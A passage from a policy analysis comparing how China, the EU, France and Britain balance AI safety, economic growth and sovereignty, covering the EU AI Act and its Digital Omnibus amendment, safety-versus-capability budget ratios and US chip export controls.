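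But the final version of the 2023 rules was less strict than the draft, and called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. Singer and colleagues connect the change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The leadership's goal seems to be for companies to build and sell AI as fast as they can, on the condition that it does not weaken the party's control over what people read.

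Outside political content, Chinese regulators often let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes this "trigger-based regulation", which the Five-Year Plan endorses for new industries, in DigiChina's collection. The approach can work well for faulty products, but it would fail against a system that nobody could bring back under control. *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, an analysis by Geopolitechs, finds a similarly flexible approach in that policy, alongside plans for AI legislation and better procedures for assessing and registering models.

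AI also strengthens the party's control. The Five-Year Plan promotes using AI for policing, managing cyberspace and improving "monitoring and early warning". These benefits give the leadership a reason to keep developing AI, but it also has a separate reason to fear any system that might stop obeying.

### Self-reliance

The headline of Xinhua's summary of the Politburo session mentions self-reliance first. Xi told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software and to build a hardware and software system that is *zizhu kekong*. CSET translates the term as "autonomously controllable", meaning free of foreign dependence.

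American export controls made this more urgent. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute finds the new five-year plan much more explicit than the previous one about breaking bottlenecks and securing critical technologies. The new plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) uses the stronger phrase "extraordinary measures".

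Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the plan also responds to the controls by trying to waste less computing power. She cites an estimate that about 28 per cent of potential users in China rely on cloud services, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Many offices and state companies run their own small data centres and compete for the same scarce chips. The planned national computing network would send work to data centres with spare capacity.

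Self-reliance can conflict with speed. A developer that has to use domestic chips will train its models more slowly whenever foreign chips are better. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. This suggests that Beijing will accept some inefficiency now to avoid dependence later. A government trying to reach superintelligence within two or three years would have less reason to do so.

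### How far catastrophic risk has entered official thinking

Chinese scientists warned of the danger before party leaders did. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. He and his colleagues argued that, without enough safeguards, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan considers the paper important because Gao had given the expert lecture at the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018. Later in 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi used the same wording in his October 2023 proposals on international governance.

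Xi used stronger and more specific language at the 2025 Politburo session, where he said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, note in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders had not described AI risks as unprecedented before. They add that summaries of Politburo sessions usually give safety a sentence or two, while this one gave it a whole paragraph. Most of the measures Xi called for reappear in the Five-Year Plan.

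Neither text describes what the emergency might be, and Xi did not name a type of model. The Five-Year Plan's section on AI regulation singles out only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, which are all forms of misuse. Later statements were more direct. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and a September 2026 safety framework discusses AI improving itself. Both appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of statements compiled by an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The list leaves out evidence on the other side, but these statements make it hard to argue that loss of control is a purely Western worry.

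The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-documented attempt to turn such concern into an institution. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews to trace its origins to a few well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's public champion.

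These experts already knew their foreign counterparts. Yao and Xue had joined Western scientists in warning about extreme risks, and a Chinese delegation attended the Bletchley summit. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. The winning design was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so the government did not have to choose among them. The network's leaders presented it in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit.

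The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government, but it does not appear to test models itself. As of mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. The association's website appeared only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

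Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are sincerely worried, but think the government backed them mainly to gain a place in global discussions. They also conclude that Chinese leaders rank safety below economic growth, and the evidence supports this. The association requires little of the government and imposes nothing on developers, so, like other safety institutes, it is weak evidence of how highly a government ranks safety. The 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, took on a little more, though an industry alliance, not a regulator, collected the signatures.

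The association may matter more as a channel for advice. Singer and colleagues see signs of the experts' influence in Xi's 2025 speech, and they expect attention to return to risk if there is a serious accident. So far, the government has burdened its own companies to control political speech, but there is no comparable evidence that it has done so to prevent loss of control over AI.

### Rivalry as the greater danger

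Some Chinese scholars worry more about the United States than about AI. Arcesati and Creemers discuss an article in which Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a graduate student, argue that Washington uses its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony. Huang and Yao expect generative AI to divide the world into haves and have-nots, and warn that Western countries will use it to manipulate Chinese public opinion. They propose that China build regional organisations that share models and training data with friendly countries. Arcesati writes that such pessimism became more common in China after the United States began to restrict chip exports.

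Sheehan thinks China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about safety. Triolo, in DigiChina's collection, believes they probably see falling behind as an existential threat, partly because they increasingly suspect that Washington wants to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. If he is right, American talk of a race has become one of the dangers Chinese policy responds to.

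Qi Haotian writes that neither China nor the United States is willing to make concessions over military AI on its own initiative. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. He sees this partly as a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other, but says both also want to use the technology to change the situation in their favour. In Jervis's terms, that wish is an offensive motive, which fits a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Qi's claim is more credible than an accusation against a rival because he attributes this motive to his own country too, in a collection published in English.

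Other contributors to the collection put more emphasis on shared risks. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that some AI risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, suggests that China and the United States should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and lists loss of control among the risks they share. The centre holds regular talks with American experts, so Xiao and Sun may be more inclined towards cooperation than officials are. Qi also supports joint work on risk, so wanting military superiority does not rule out fearing an accident.

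### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A government is racing, in this sense, only if it makes being first a national goal and concentrates its resources on that goal; wanting models as good as America's is not enough.

The leadership's omissions support their conclusion. Helen Toner of CSET notes in DigiChina's collection that Xinhua's summary of the 2025 Politburo session does not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Zheng Nanning, the expert whom the Politburo invited, made his career in computer vision and pattern recognition. According to Loke, after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked to make computing power and data more accessible across the country and did not put key resources behind chosen AGI developers. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology,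 notes that the Five-Year Plan has a single phrase about exploring paths to general AI and that the government's 2026 work report does not mention general AI.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes this as a deliberate strategy in Xiao and colleagues' collection. He says the United States concentrates resources on a few companies' models, while China spreads computing power, data and applications through the economy and expects general capabilities to develop along the way. He thinks the Chinese approach is more stable but makes it harder to predict when breakthroughs will come. A government would probably not accept that drawback if it thought the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything.

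The best argument that China is racing starts with the same Five-Year Plan, which calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Costigan prefers the translation "general-purpose AI", but the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also the usual one for AGI. The plan also promises to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" and to study the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters, which developers of the most advanced models need. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the plan and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition, and the Chinese plan uses military metaphors and refers to winning the "strategic initiative".

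China might also be able to race toward AGI without a state project. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. He met Xi and Premier Li Qiang after his company's success in January 2025, so the leadership evidently did not hold that ambition against him. Sun describes how subsidies and procurement rules lead private companies to follow national priorities before anyone orders them to. If those companies pursue AGI with cheap electricity and state-supported chips, the government does not need to announce a race. Costigan thinks officials will tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards, and she rejects the idea that the party would forbid it out of fear of losing control.

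These arguments show that Beijing tolerates the pursuit of AGI and wants to stay close to the frontier, but not that it is trying to be first. The planned computing network will pool resources to keep scattered data centres busy and reduce costs for smaller firms, so it is not the concentrated effort that has so far been missing. A race would require reserving the best chips for one or two training runs. The ultra-large clusters could be used that way, and giving one laboratory priority over all other users would be strong evidence that the policy had changed.

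Judging by the published record, Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the government's aims, but it is less certain that they are right about those of individual companies. Secret programmes could change this conclusion, and the shortage of chips makes it hard to tell a lack of interest from a lack of means. The government's ambitions may also grow as its chances improve. MIT FutureTech quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who remembers Chinese policymakers five years ago as worried about being too far behind the United States, whereas many researchers find the new plan confident.

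Even if China is not racing, it might refuse a freeze on frontier models. A freeze might do fairly little harm to a government interested mainly in growth, but it could also preserve an American lead, which the leadership regards as a threat. Checking the freeze might require foreign inspectors to examine Chinese chips and data centres, which Xi wants to protect from foreign interference. The five texts make it fairly clear that Chinese leaders would rank falling behind as the worst outcome. They do not show whether those leaders would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, because none of them discusses what China would do if the United States agreed to hold back.

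## How the EU, France and Britain weigh safety, growth and sovereignty

The United States and China can each hope to lead in AI and fear losing to the other, but no European government is in that position. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral AI, the best-known independent European developer, has trailed the American leaders since its founding in Paris in 2023. European governments could not slow the race much by holding back, but they can decide which AI products companies may sell in Europe and how far to depend on foreign suppliers. Most of their AI policy concerns those two choices.

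### What the AI Act protects

The first article of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the law's aims: a better single market, wider use of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The EU passed the law under its treaty power to harmonise rules between member countries, so it had to present the law as a market measure, and the order of the aims is a poor guide to which mattered most. The European Commission's official web guide, *AI Act*, says the law also positions Europe to play a leading role globally.

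The Act's duties are more revealing, because they are stricter for uses of AI that could do people more harm. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, including software that sorts job applicants, decides who gets credit or controls part of a medical device. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and let people oversee it. These rules protect applicants, borrowers and patients, and the worst outcome they address is usually an injury or an injustice.

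A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Lawmakers added this chapter after ChatGPT appeared; it was not in the Commission's first draft in 2021. All developers of these models must document them and respect copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Its preamble lists risks such as biological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

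Like Biden, the EU named loss of control as a risk, but it gave its regulator more power. The Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. If that fails, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market, and it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect in August 2026. No American order since 2019 has let officials stop a model's release.

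Even so, the Act falls far short of the limits that mutual restraint would require. It doesn't cap capability, and it exempts military uses and most research and development before a model reaches the market. It also largely doesn't apply to a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and never offers it in Europe.

### France and the fight over general-purpose models

French governments had worried about dependence on American and Chinese technology since at least 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron launched the country's first AI strategy. They had also backed strict European rules for large online platforms, nearly all of them American. In the first half of 2022, France chaired the negotiations that produced two such laws.

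The AI Act was different because its new chapter would bind a French company, Mistral, which was a few months old in the autumn of 2023. Macron had promised public money to build national champions. Cédric O, a former digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned publicly against heavy rules. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, with no penalties at first. Germany had a potential champion of its own, Aleph Alpha. The dispute nearly prevented the whole law from passing.

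Negotiators settled the dispute in December by reserving the heaviest duties for models above the computing threshold. The models published by France's Mistral were then well below it, while OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably above it. The threshold has a technical justification, since models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable, but it also spared Mistral those duties for the time being. Macron was still unhappy, and days later he warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent".

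The sovereignty argument looked weaker after February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake. This angered members of the European Parliament who had heard that the rules would crush an independent European alternative. The episode is still good evidence of what the French government wanted, because the government supported regulating foreign companies but resisted regulation of a French one.

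French leaders may also have doubted that the danger was large. An expert commission that reported to Macron in March 2024 focused mostly on investment, training and computing power. France set up its own safety institute in January 2025, but by coordinating existing bodies rather than creating a new legal entity. At the Paris summit the following month, Macron promised simpler rules so that Europe could "resynchronise" with the rest of the world.

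### The turn to competitiveness and sovereignty

By then Brussels was moving in the same direction. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on EU competitiveness that blamed much of Europe's slow growth on its weakness in digital technology. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a later bill, summarises his argument that computing power and AI would speed up the digital transformation of the economy, which would drive long-term growth and eventually raise living standards. Draghi also criticised the burden of EU technology rules, and a year later he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI.

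In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed in April. It opens by committing the EU to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence" and describes the "global race for leadership" as "far from over". Its largest project is a set of up to five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, four times as many as the EU's best AI supercomputers had. They would train models "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which the plan forecasts will match human capabilities. The same passage then discusses processors, energy and water, but not how to keep such a system under control.

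The plan keeps the AI Act and describes the safety of European AI as "a selling point for European providers". If safety helps to sell AI, it doesn't conflict with growth, and the Commission avoids having to choose between them. Trump's AI Action Plan, published three months later, avoided a similar choice by arguing that research on controlling AI helps defence. The Commission did admit that companies, especially small ones, needed help to comply with the Act.

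Sovereignty is the other main theme. The Commission says Europe needs the gigafactories to compete and "maintain its strategic autonomy". It also wants public buyers to favour European suppliers in critical technologies, and hopes Europe will eventually make its own AI processors. The fear of dependence has grown since. According to the European Parliament briefing, American companies dominate almost every layer of the software Europeans use, while Washington has increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Sovereignty also protects the EU's ability to make safety rules, because a government that relies on a foreign supplier is in a poor position to regulate it.

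In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity and reduce reliance on foreign providers. Some non-European companies call the bill discriminatory, but Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, find that it treats dependence as a problem of information security and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. If they are right, the EU wants sovereignty but has so far been reluctant to pursue it by shutting out the American services that its own public bodies use.

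In 2025, von der Leyen called European AI essential to the continent's future independence. She lowered that ambition in her State of the Union speech of September 2026, arguing that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major shift. It was narrower than that suggests, because Europe still wanted control over the infrastructure, and the same speech promised more computing capacity and less dependence on foreign supply chains. Von der Leyen also called for Europe to "pace the frontier", the phrase Dario Amodei used in the same month, and planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks.

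### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission extended the competitiveness agenda to the AI Act by proposing to amend the law, most of which did not yet apply. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
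| AI safety parts in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules | Machinery law, which must add matching rules by August 2028 |
| Systems in high-risk fields that the supplier considers harmless | Entry in a public database | A shorter entry |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies support its development |
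| "Nudification" apps | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025 | Same date; the EU's AI Office supervises more systems built on them |

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives late preparations as the main reason for postponing the rules. Many member countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce them, and the technical standards that companies could use to prove compliance were not ready. The Commission argued that starting on time would have raised costs and slowed innovation. It estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million, less than one euro for each EU resident. It carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

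European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, disputes that description. Its *AI Omnibus deal* calls the amendment deregulation presented as simplification, and argues that people will face AI in policing, migration and the workplace for longer without the Act's protections. EDRi also expects companies to learn that they can reopen a law they dislike before it applies. Amnesty International's *EU* lists Access Now and AlgorithmWatch among the groups that joined the appeal to reject the deal.

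The EU's data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) welcomed simpler procedures but asked lawmakers to keep the original dates where they could. They also objected to a plan to exempt systems from registration if their suppliers considered them harmless, because companies would be tempted to claim the exemption to avoid public scrutiny. Parliament and the member governments kept the register but reduced the information in it.

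In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only gained time. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) partly supports her view, since it presents the survival of the law's main provisions as a merit of the deal.

The missing standards were a real problem, and postponing a rule that nobody can yet follow reveals little about priorities. But they do not explain why lawmakers shortened the register entries and weakened the duty to train staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies both changes by the burden on companies. The missing standards also do not explain why lawmakers moved machinery to a separate law, which the Commission had not proposed. European companies are strong in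 machinery, and the recitals refer to fostering innovation there. In these cases lawmakers gave up some protection to reduce costs, though both the savings and the loss of protection were small.

The nudification ban shows they were also willing to add restrictions. It covers apps built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and general image generators that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. EDRi considers the harm severe but calls the ban a headline that distracts from the wider rollback. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

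Almost none of the dispute over the Digital Omnibus concerned catastrophic risks. The postponed rules cover hiring software and medical devices, while the duties for the most capable models stayed on schedule. The Omnibus is therefore evidence of how the EU weighs growth against ordinary harms, but it has little bearing on whether the EU would prefer mutual restraint to an AI race.

### Britain from Bletchley to growth

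Britain took the risk of losing control of AI seriously earlier than most governments. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 aimed to make the country a "global AI superpower", but said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

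In the same speech, Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". His government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and paid for a safety institute to study the most advanced models. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop such models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The British government moved faster on growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contains 50 recommendations, all of which Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to take forward. They include a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, special zones for data centres, and a unit called UK Sovereign AI to secure a British stake in frontier companies. Regulators would have to report each year on how they had helped AI drive innovation and growth. The plan keeps the safety institute,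 which was renamed a month later. To build trust and increase adoption, it also promotes companies that check AI products.

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. The new emphasis therefore probably came more from the task the government gave him than from new advisers. Slow growth was Labour's main economic problem, and a document about opportunities would naturally say less about danger than a speech before a safety summit.

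The language also changed more than the policy did. Neither government limited what a frontier developer could build. Britain talked most about losing control of AI but passed no law on it, while the EU passed a demanding law that mainly addresses other harms. The strength of a country's AI law is therefore a poor measure of how much its leaders fear a catastrophe.

### A different ranking, or less to lose?

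Europe may have a stronger law than the United States because its governments care more about safety. They may also have less to lose from regulation, because the companies that bear the heaviest duties are mostly American.

The worked example can also show how a country's position alone might affect its choice. In that example, a government gives up a lead once the risk of catastrophe exceeds (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *D*), or about 3.6 per cent, where *L* is the value of leading, *R* is the value of restraint and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If a country cannot lead, fast progress abroad might be worth 50 to it, because it can buy the products, and slower progress 45. Using these values for *L* and *R*, and keeping *D* at 1,000, gives a threshold of 5 / 1,050, or about 0.5 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the potential leader would race and the follower would ask everyone to slow down,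 although both fear the catastrophe equally. The follower's numbers are as invented as the rest, but they illustrate why von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier is weak evidence of greater fear, since she was mostly asking other countries' companies to slow down.

France's conduct in 2023 and the special treatment of machinery both support this explanation. But being a follower cannot fully explain the EU's approach, because other followers have chosen differently. Britain has no comparable law, and the AI law that Japan passed in May 2025 contains no penalties. The EU also regulates chemicals strictly, although some of the world's largest chemical companies are German. Regulation can also limit a follower's access to foreign AI. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

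The EU probably does place more weight than the United States on health, product safety and individual rights, and not having a leading AI company probably made it easier to write these priorities into a law on AI. The lack of a leading company can by itself explain why the EU is more willing to choose mutual restraint over a race and see frontier development slow down. It is unknown whether its leaders would still want a slowdown if a European company were ahead, and the French example suggests that some would not.

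The Commission's use of its new powers over general-purpose models will provide better evidence. If it restricts a model that European businesses already depend on, it will be harming its own economy for the sake of safety. A government that regulates only when it has little to lose would avoid doing that. The Commission's treatment of a European developer would be just as informative. If Mistral or a successor reached the frontier and the Commission enforced the rules as strictly as it did against American companies, despite French objections, Europe's position in the AI industry would explain much less of its policy. The rules for AI in machinery will provide a smaller test by August 2028, the deadline for the Commission to add protections to machinery law that match those in the AI Act.

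Europe could also back its call for pacing with a concession, by offering to put its gigafactories under the same limits as American and Chinese data centres and to let foreign inspectors in. Because the gigafactories are meant to train frontier models, this would mean giving up some of the sovereignty they are supposed to provide.

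## Whether spending and export controls match the words

In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid for public money to build its AI gigafactories. Less than two months later, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier". The gigafactories will cost billions, so the spending is better evidence of what the EU wants than the speech is. Readers can check other governments' statements against their budgets and export controls in the same way.

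### Money for safety and money for capability

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts funding for CAISI, the American testing body, at $11 million for the 2026 financial year and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI, while the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan.

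The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion in 2027 for "sovereign AI infrastructure", about 1,600 times the request for CAISI. This infrastructure includes government-owned data centres, a central facility for training models and computing equipment that can travel with troops. Its stated purpose is "enduring strategic advantage". MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as paying for a multi-year effort, but even a fifth of it would be more than 300 times CAISI's request.

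The same document includes a request for $53.6 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Most of this has little to do with frontier models. The total includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, but only $4.5 billion for the software that lets autonomous systems work together. Still, the request is far larger than the $225.9 million that the group in charge of the programme received in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). All these 2027 figures are requests, and Congress decides what the department gets.

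Britain spends much more on testing than the United States. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, that £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the rest of the plan gets about seven times as much as the institute. The rest includes up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit, as well as a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, for which the settlement gives no separate figure. In a June 2025 speech, Starmer put the extra money for computing at £1 billion, about four times the institute's share. The research funding agency UKRI has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Some of that is for work on explaining how AI systems reach their results,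 which could help both safety and sales.

The European Commission pays for its AI Office from several budget lines, so the office's staff is easier to count than its spending. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported that the Commission took the original money from Digital Europe, a programme that pays for supercomputing and cybersecurity, and told member countries not to count on additional financing. When the Commission proposed expanding the office's enforcement role under the Digital Omnibus, it asked for 38 more people and estimated the extra cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. One line of that estimate, in a document from the Council of the EU, allows €2.6 million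 for 48 people for six months. At that rate, about €110,000 a year each, a staff of 140 would cost around €15 million a year.

The office also buys outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for assessing the risks of general-purpose models, with a separate contract for loss of control. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts that contract at €1.8 million, the same amount as the contract for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The sum is tiny, but it is set aside for loss of control, and the British and American figures do not list such spending separately.

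By contrast, InvestAI has a €200 billion target, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to OECD's *InvestAI* (2026). Most of the target is private money, so the public contribution to the gigafactories is a fairer comparison with spending on the AI Office's staff. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts that contribution at up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. It would help build up to seven sites, two more than the Commission planned in 2025. Most of the public money will come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and has yet to be agreed by governments, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If the full €10 billion were spread evenly over eight years, annual public spending on gigafactories would be about 80 times what the EU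 spends on the AI Office's staff.

For China, only spending on AI capability can be counted. In January 2025 the state set up a national AI investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). Part of the money comes from the third state chip fund, which has 344 billion yuan in capital according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), so adding the two funds together would count some money twice. In December the state launched a broader fund that covers chips and biotechnology as well as AI. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reports that the central government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes to mobilise a trillion.

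China has no obvious equivalent of CAISI's budget to compare with these funds. Its safety association seemed to have no money of its own in mid-2025, but members such as Tsinghua University pay for safety research themselves. Chinese spending is therefore above zero, but any ratio between it and these funds would be a guess.

| Government | Safety | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $28 million requested for CAISI, 2027 | $46 billion requested for military AI infrastructure, 2027 | About 1,600 to 1 |
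| Britain | £240 million for the AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £1.76 billion for the rest of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | About 7 to 1 |
| EU | About €15 million a year for AI Office staff (estimate) | About €1.25 billion a year for gigafactories, if spread over eight years | About 80 to 1 |
| China | Unknown | 60.06 billion yuan in the national AI fund, 2025 | Unknown |

### What the ratios are worth

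The American and British rows of the table are not directly comparable, because the American row contains a military request and the British row a civilian plan. Taken literally, they would suggest that Britain cares about safety more than 200 times as much as the United States does. If CAISI's $10 million is instead compared with the other $45 million that NIST had for AI in 2026, the American ratio falls to 4.5 to 1, and the United States looks more careful than Britain.

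Safety testing is also cheap. An institute tests models that companies have already paid to train, and it can do this well with a few hundred people and some rented computing power. Even a government very afraid of losing control of AI would spend far more on data centres than on testing if it also wanted AI in its hospitals and armed forces. The table also leaves out private spending, although the largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. It leaves out secret spending too, both on safety and on other AI work. The Department of War wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but gives no public details, and the NSA's tests under the June 2026 order would count as safety spending, but their cost is secret.

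Changes in a single budget over time are more informative. DSIT says the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year is enough "to maintain current operations". Because the figure does not rise with inflation, its real value will fall slightly each year while the models the institute tests become much more capable. DSIT's total research budget, by contrast, is growing in real terms.

The administration favoured CAISI in its 2027 budget request, asking Congress to raise its funding by more than 150 per cent while cutting NIST's laboratories by about 14 per cent. But Gates and Szakal say the increase is mainly meant to speed up innovation, spread the use of American AI abroad and achieve "dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI would also test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse Chinese models, which an administration that put national advantage first would want too.

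How a government distributes money for AI capability can also indicate its goals. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that Chinese government funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade. Local governments manage many of the funds, which spread money across the country, including to poorer regions where private investors seldom invest. This pattern fits the goal of using AI throughout the economy better than the goal of building superintelligence first. The American request for a large government-owned training facility fits a race to superintelligence more closely, although the Department of War also justifies the facility as a cheaper alternative to the scattered chip clusters it buys now.

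### The price of the chip controls

Export controls are a sign that a government wants an advantage, and they cost more than any testing budget. In October 2022, the Biden administration issued rules requiring American companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. Officials would normally refuse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how officials closed some of the gaps a year later by covering more types of machine and extending licensing to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's operations outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

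Of the four outcomes, the controls were aimed at a unilateral lead obtained by force, since they slowed China down and required nothing of American laboratories. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, about 400 times CAISI's budget for the following year.

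However, Nvidia's shareholders bore that loss, not the government, and governments are often more willing to accept losses that fall on others. A government that preferred mutual restraint but expected China to race would also have wanted to keep the best chips from China. The controls are therefore strong evidence that Washington was willing to accept commercial losses for an advantage, but much weaker evidence that it preferred an advantage to a treaty.

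### What the sales reveal

The Trump administration then began to sell part of that advantage. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce much of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden had issued in his last week in office to control chip exports to most of the world. In July it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from such sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

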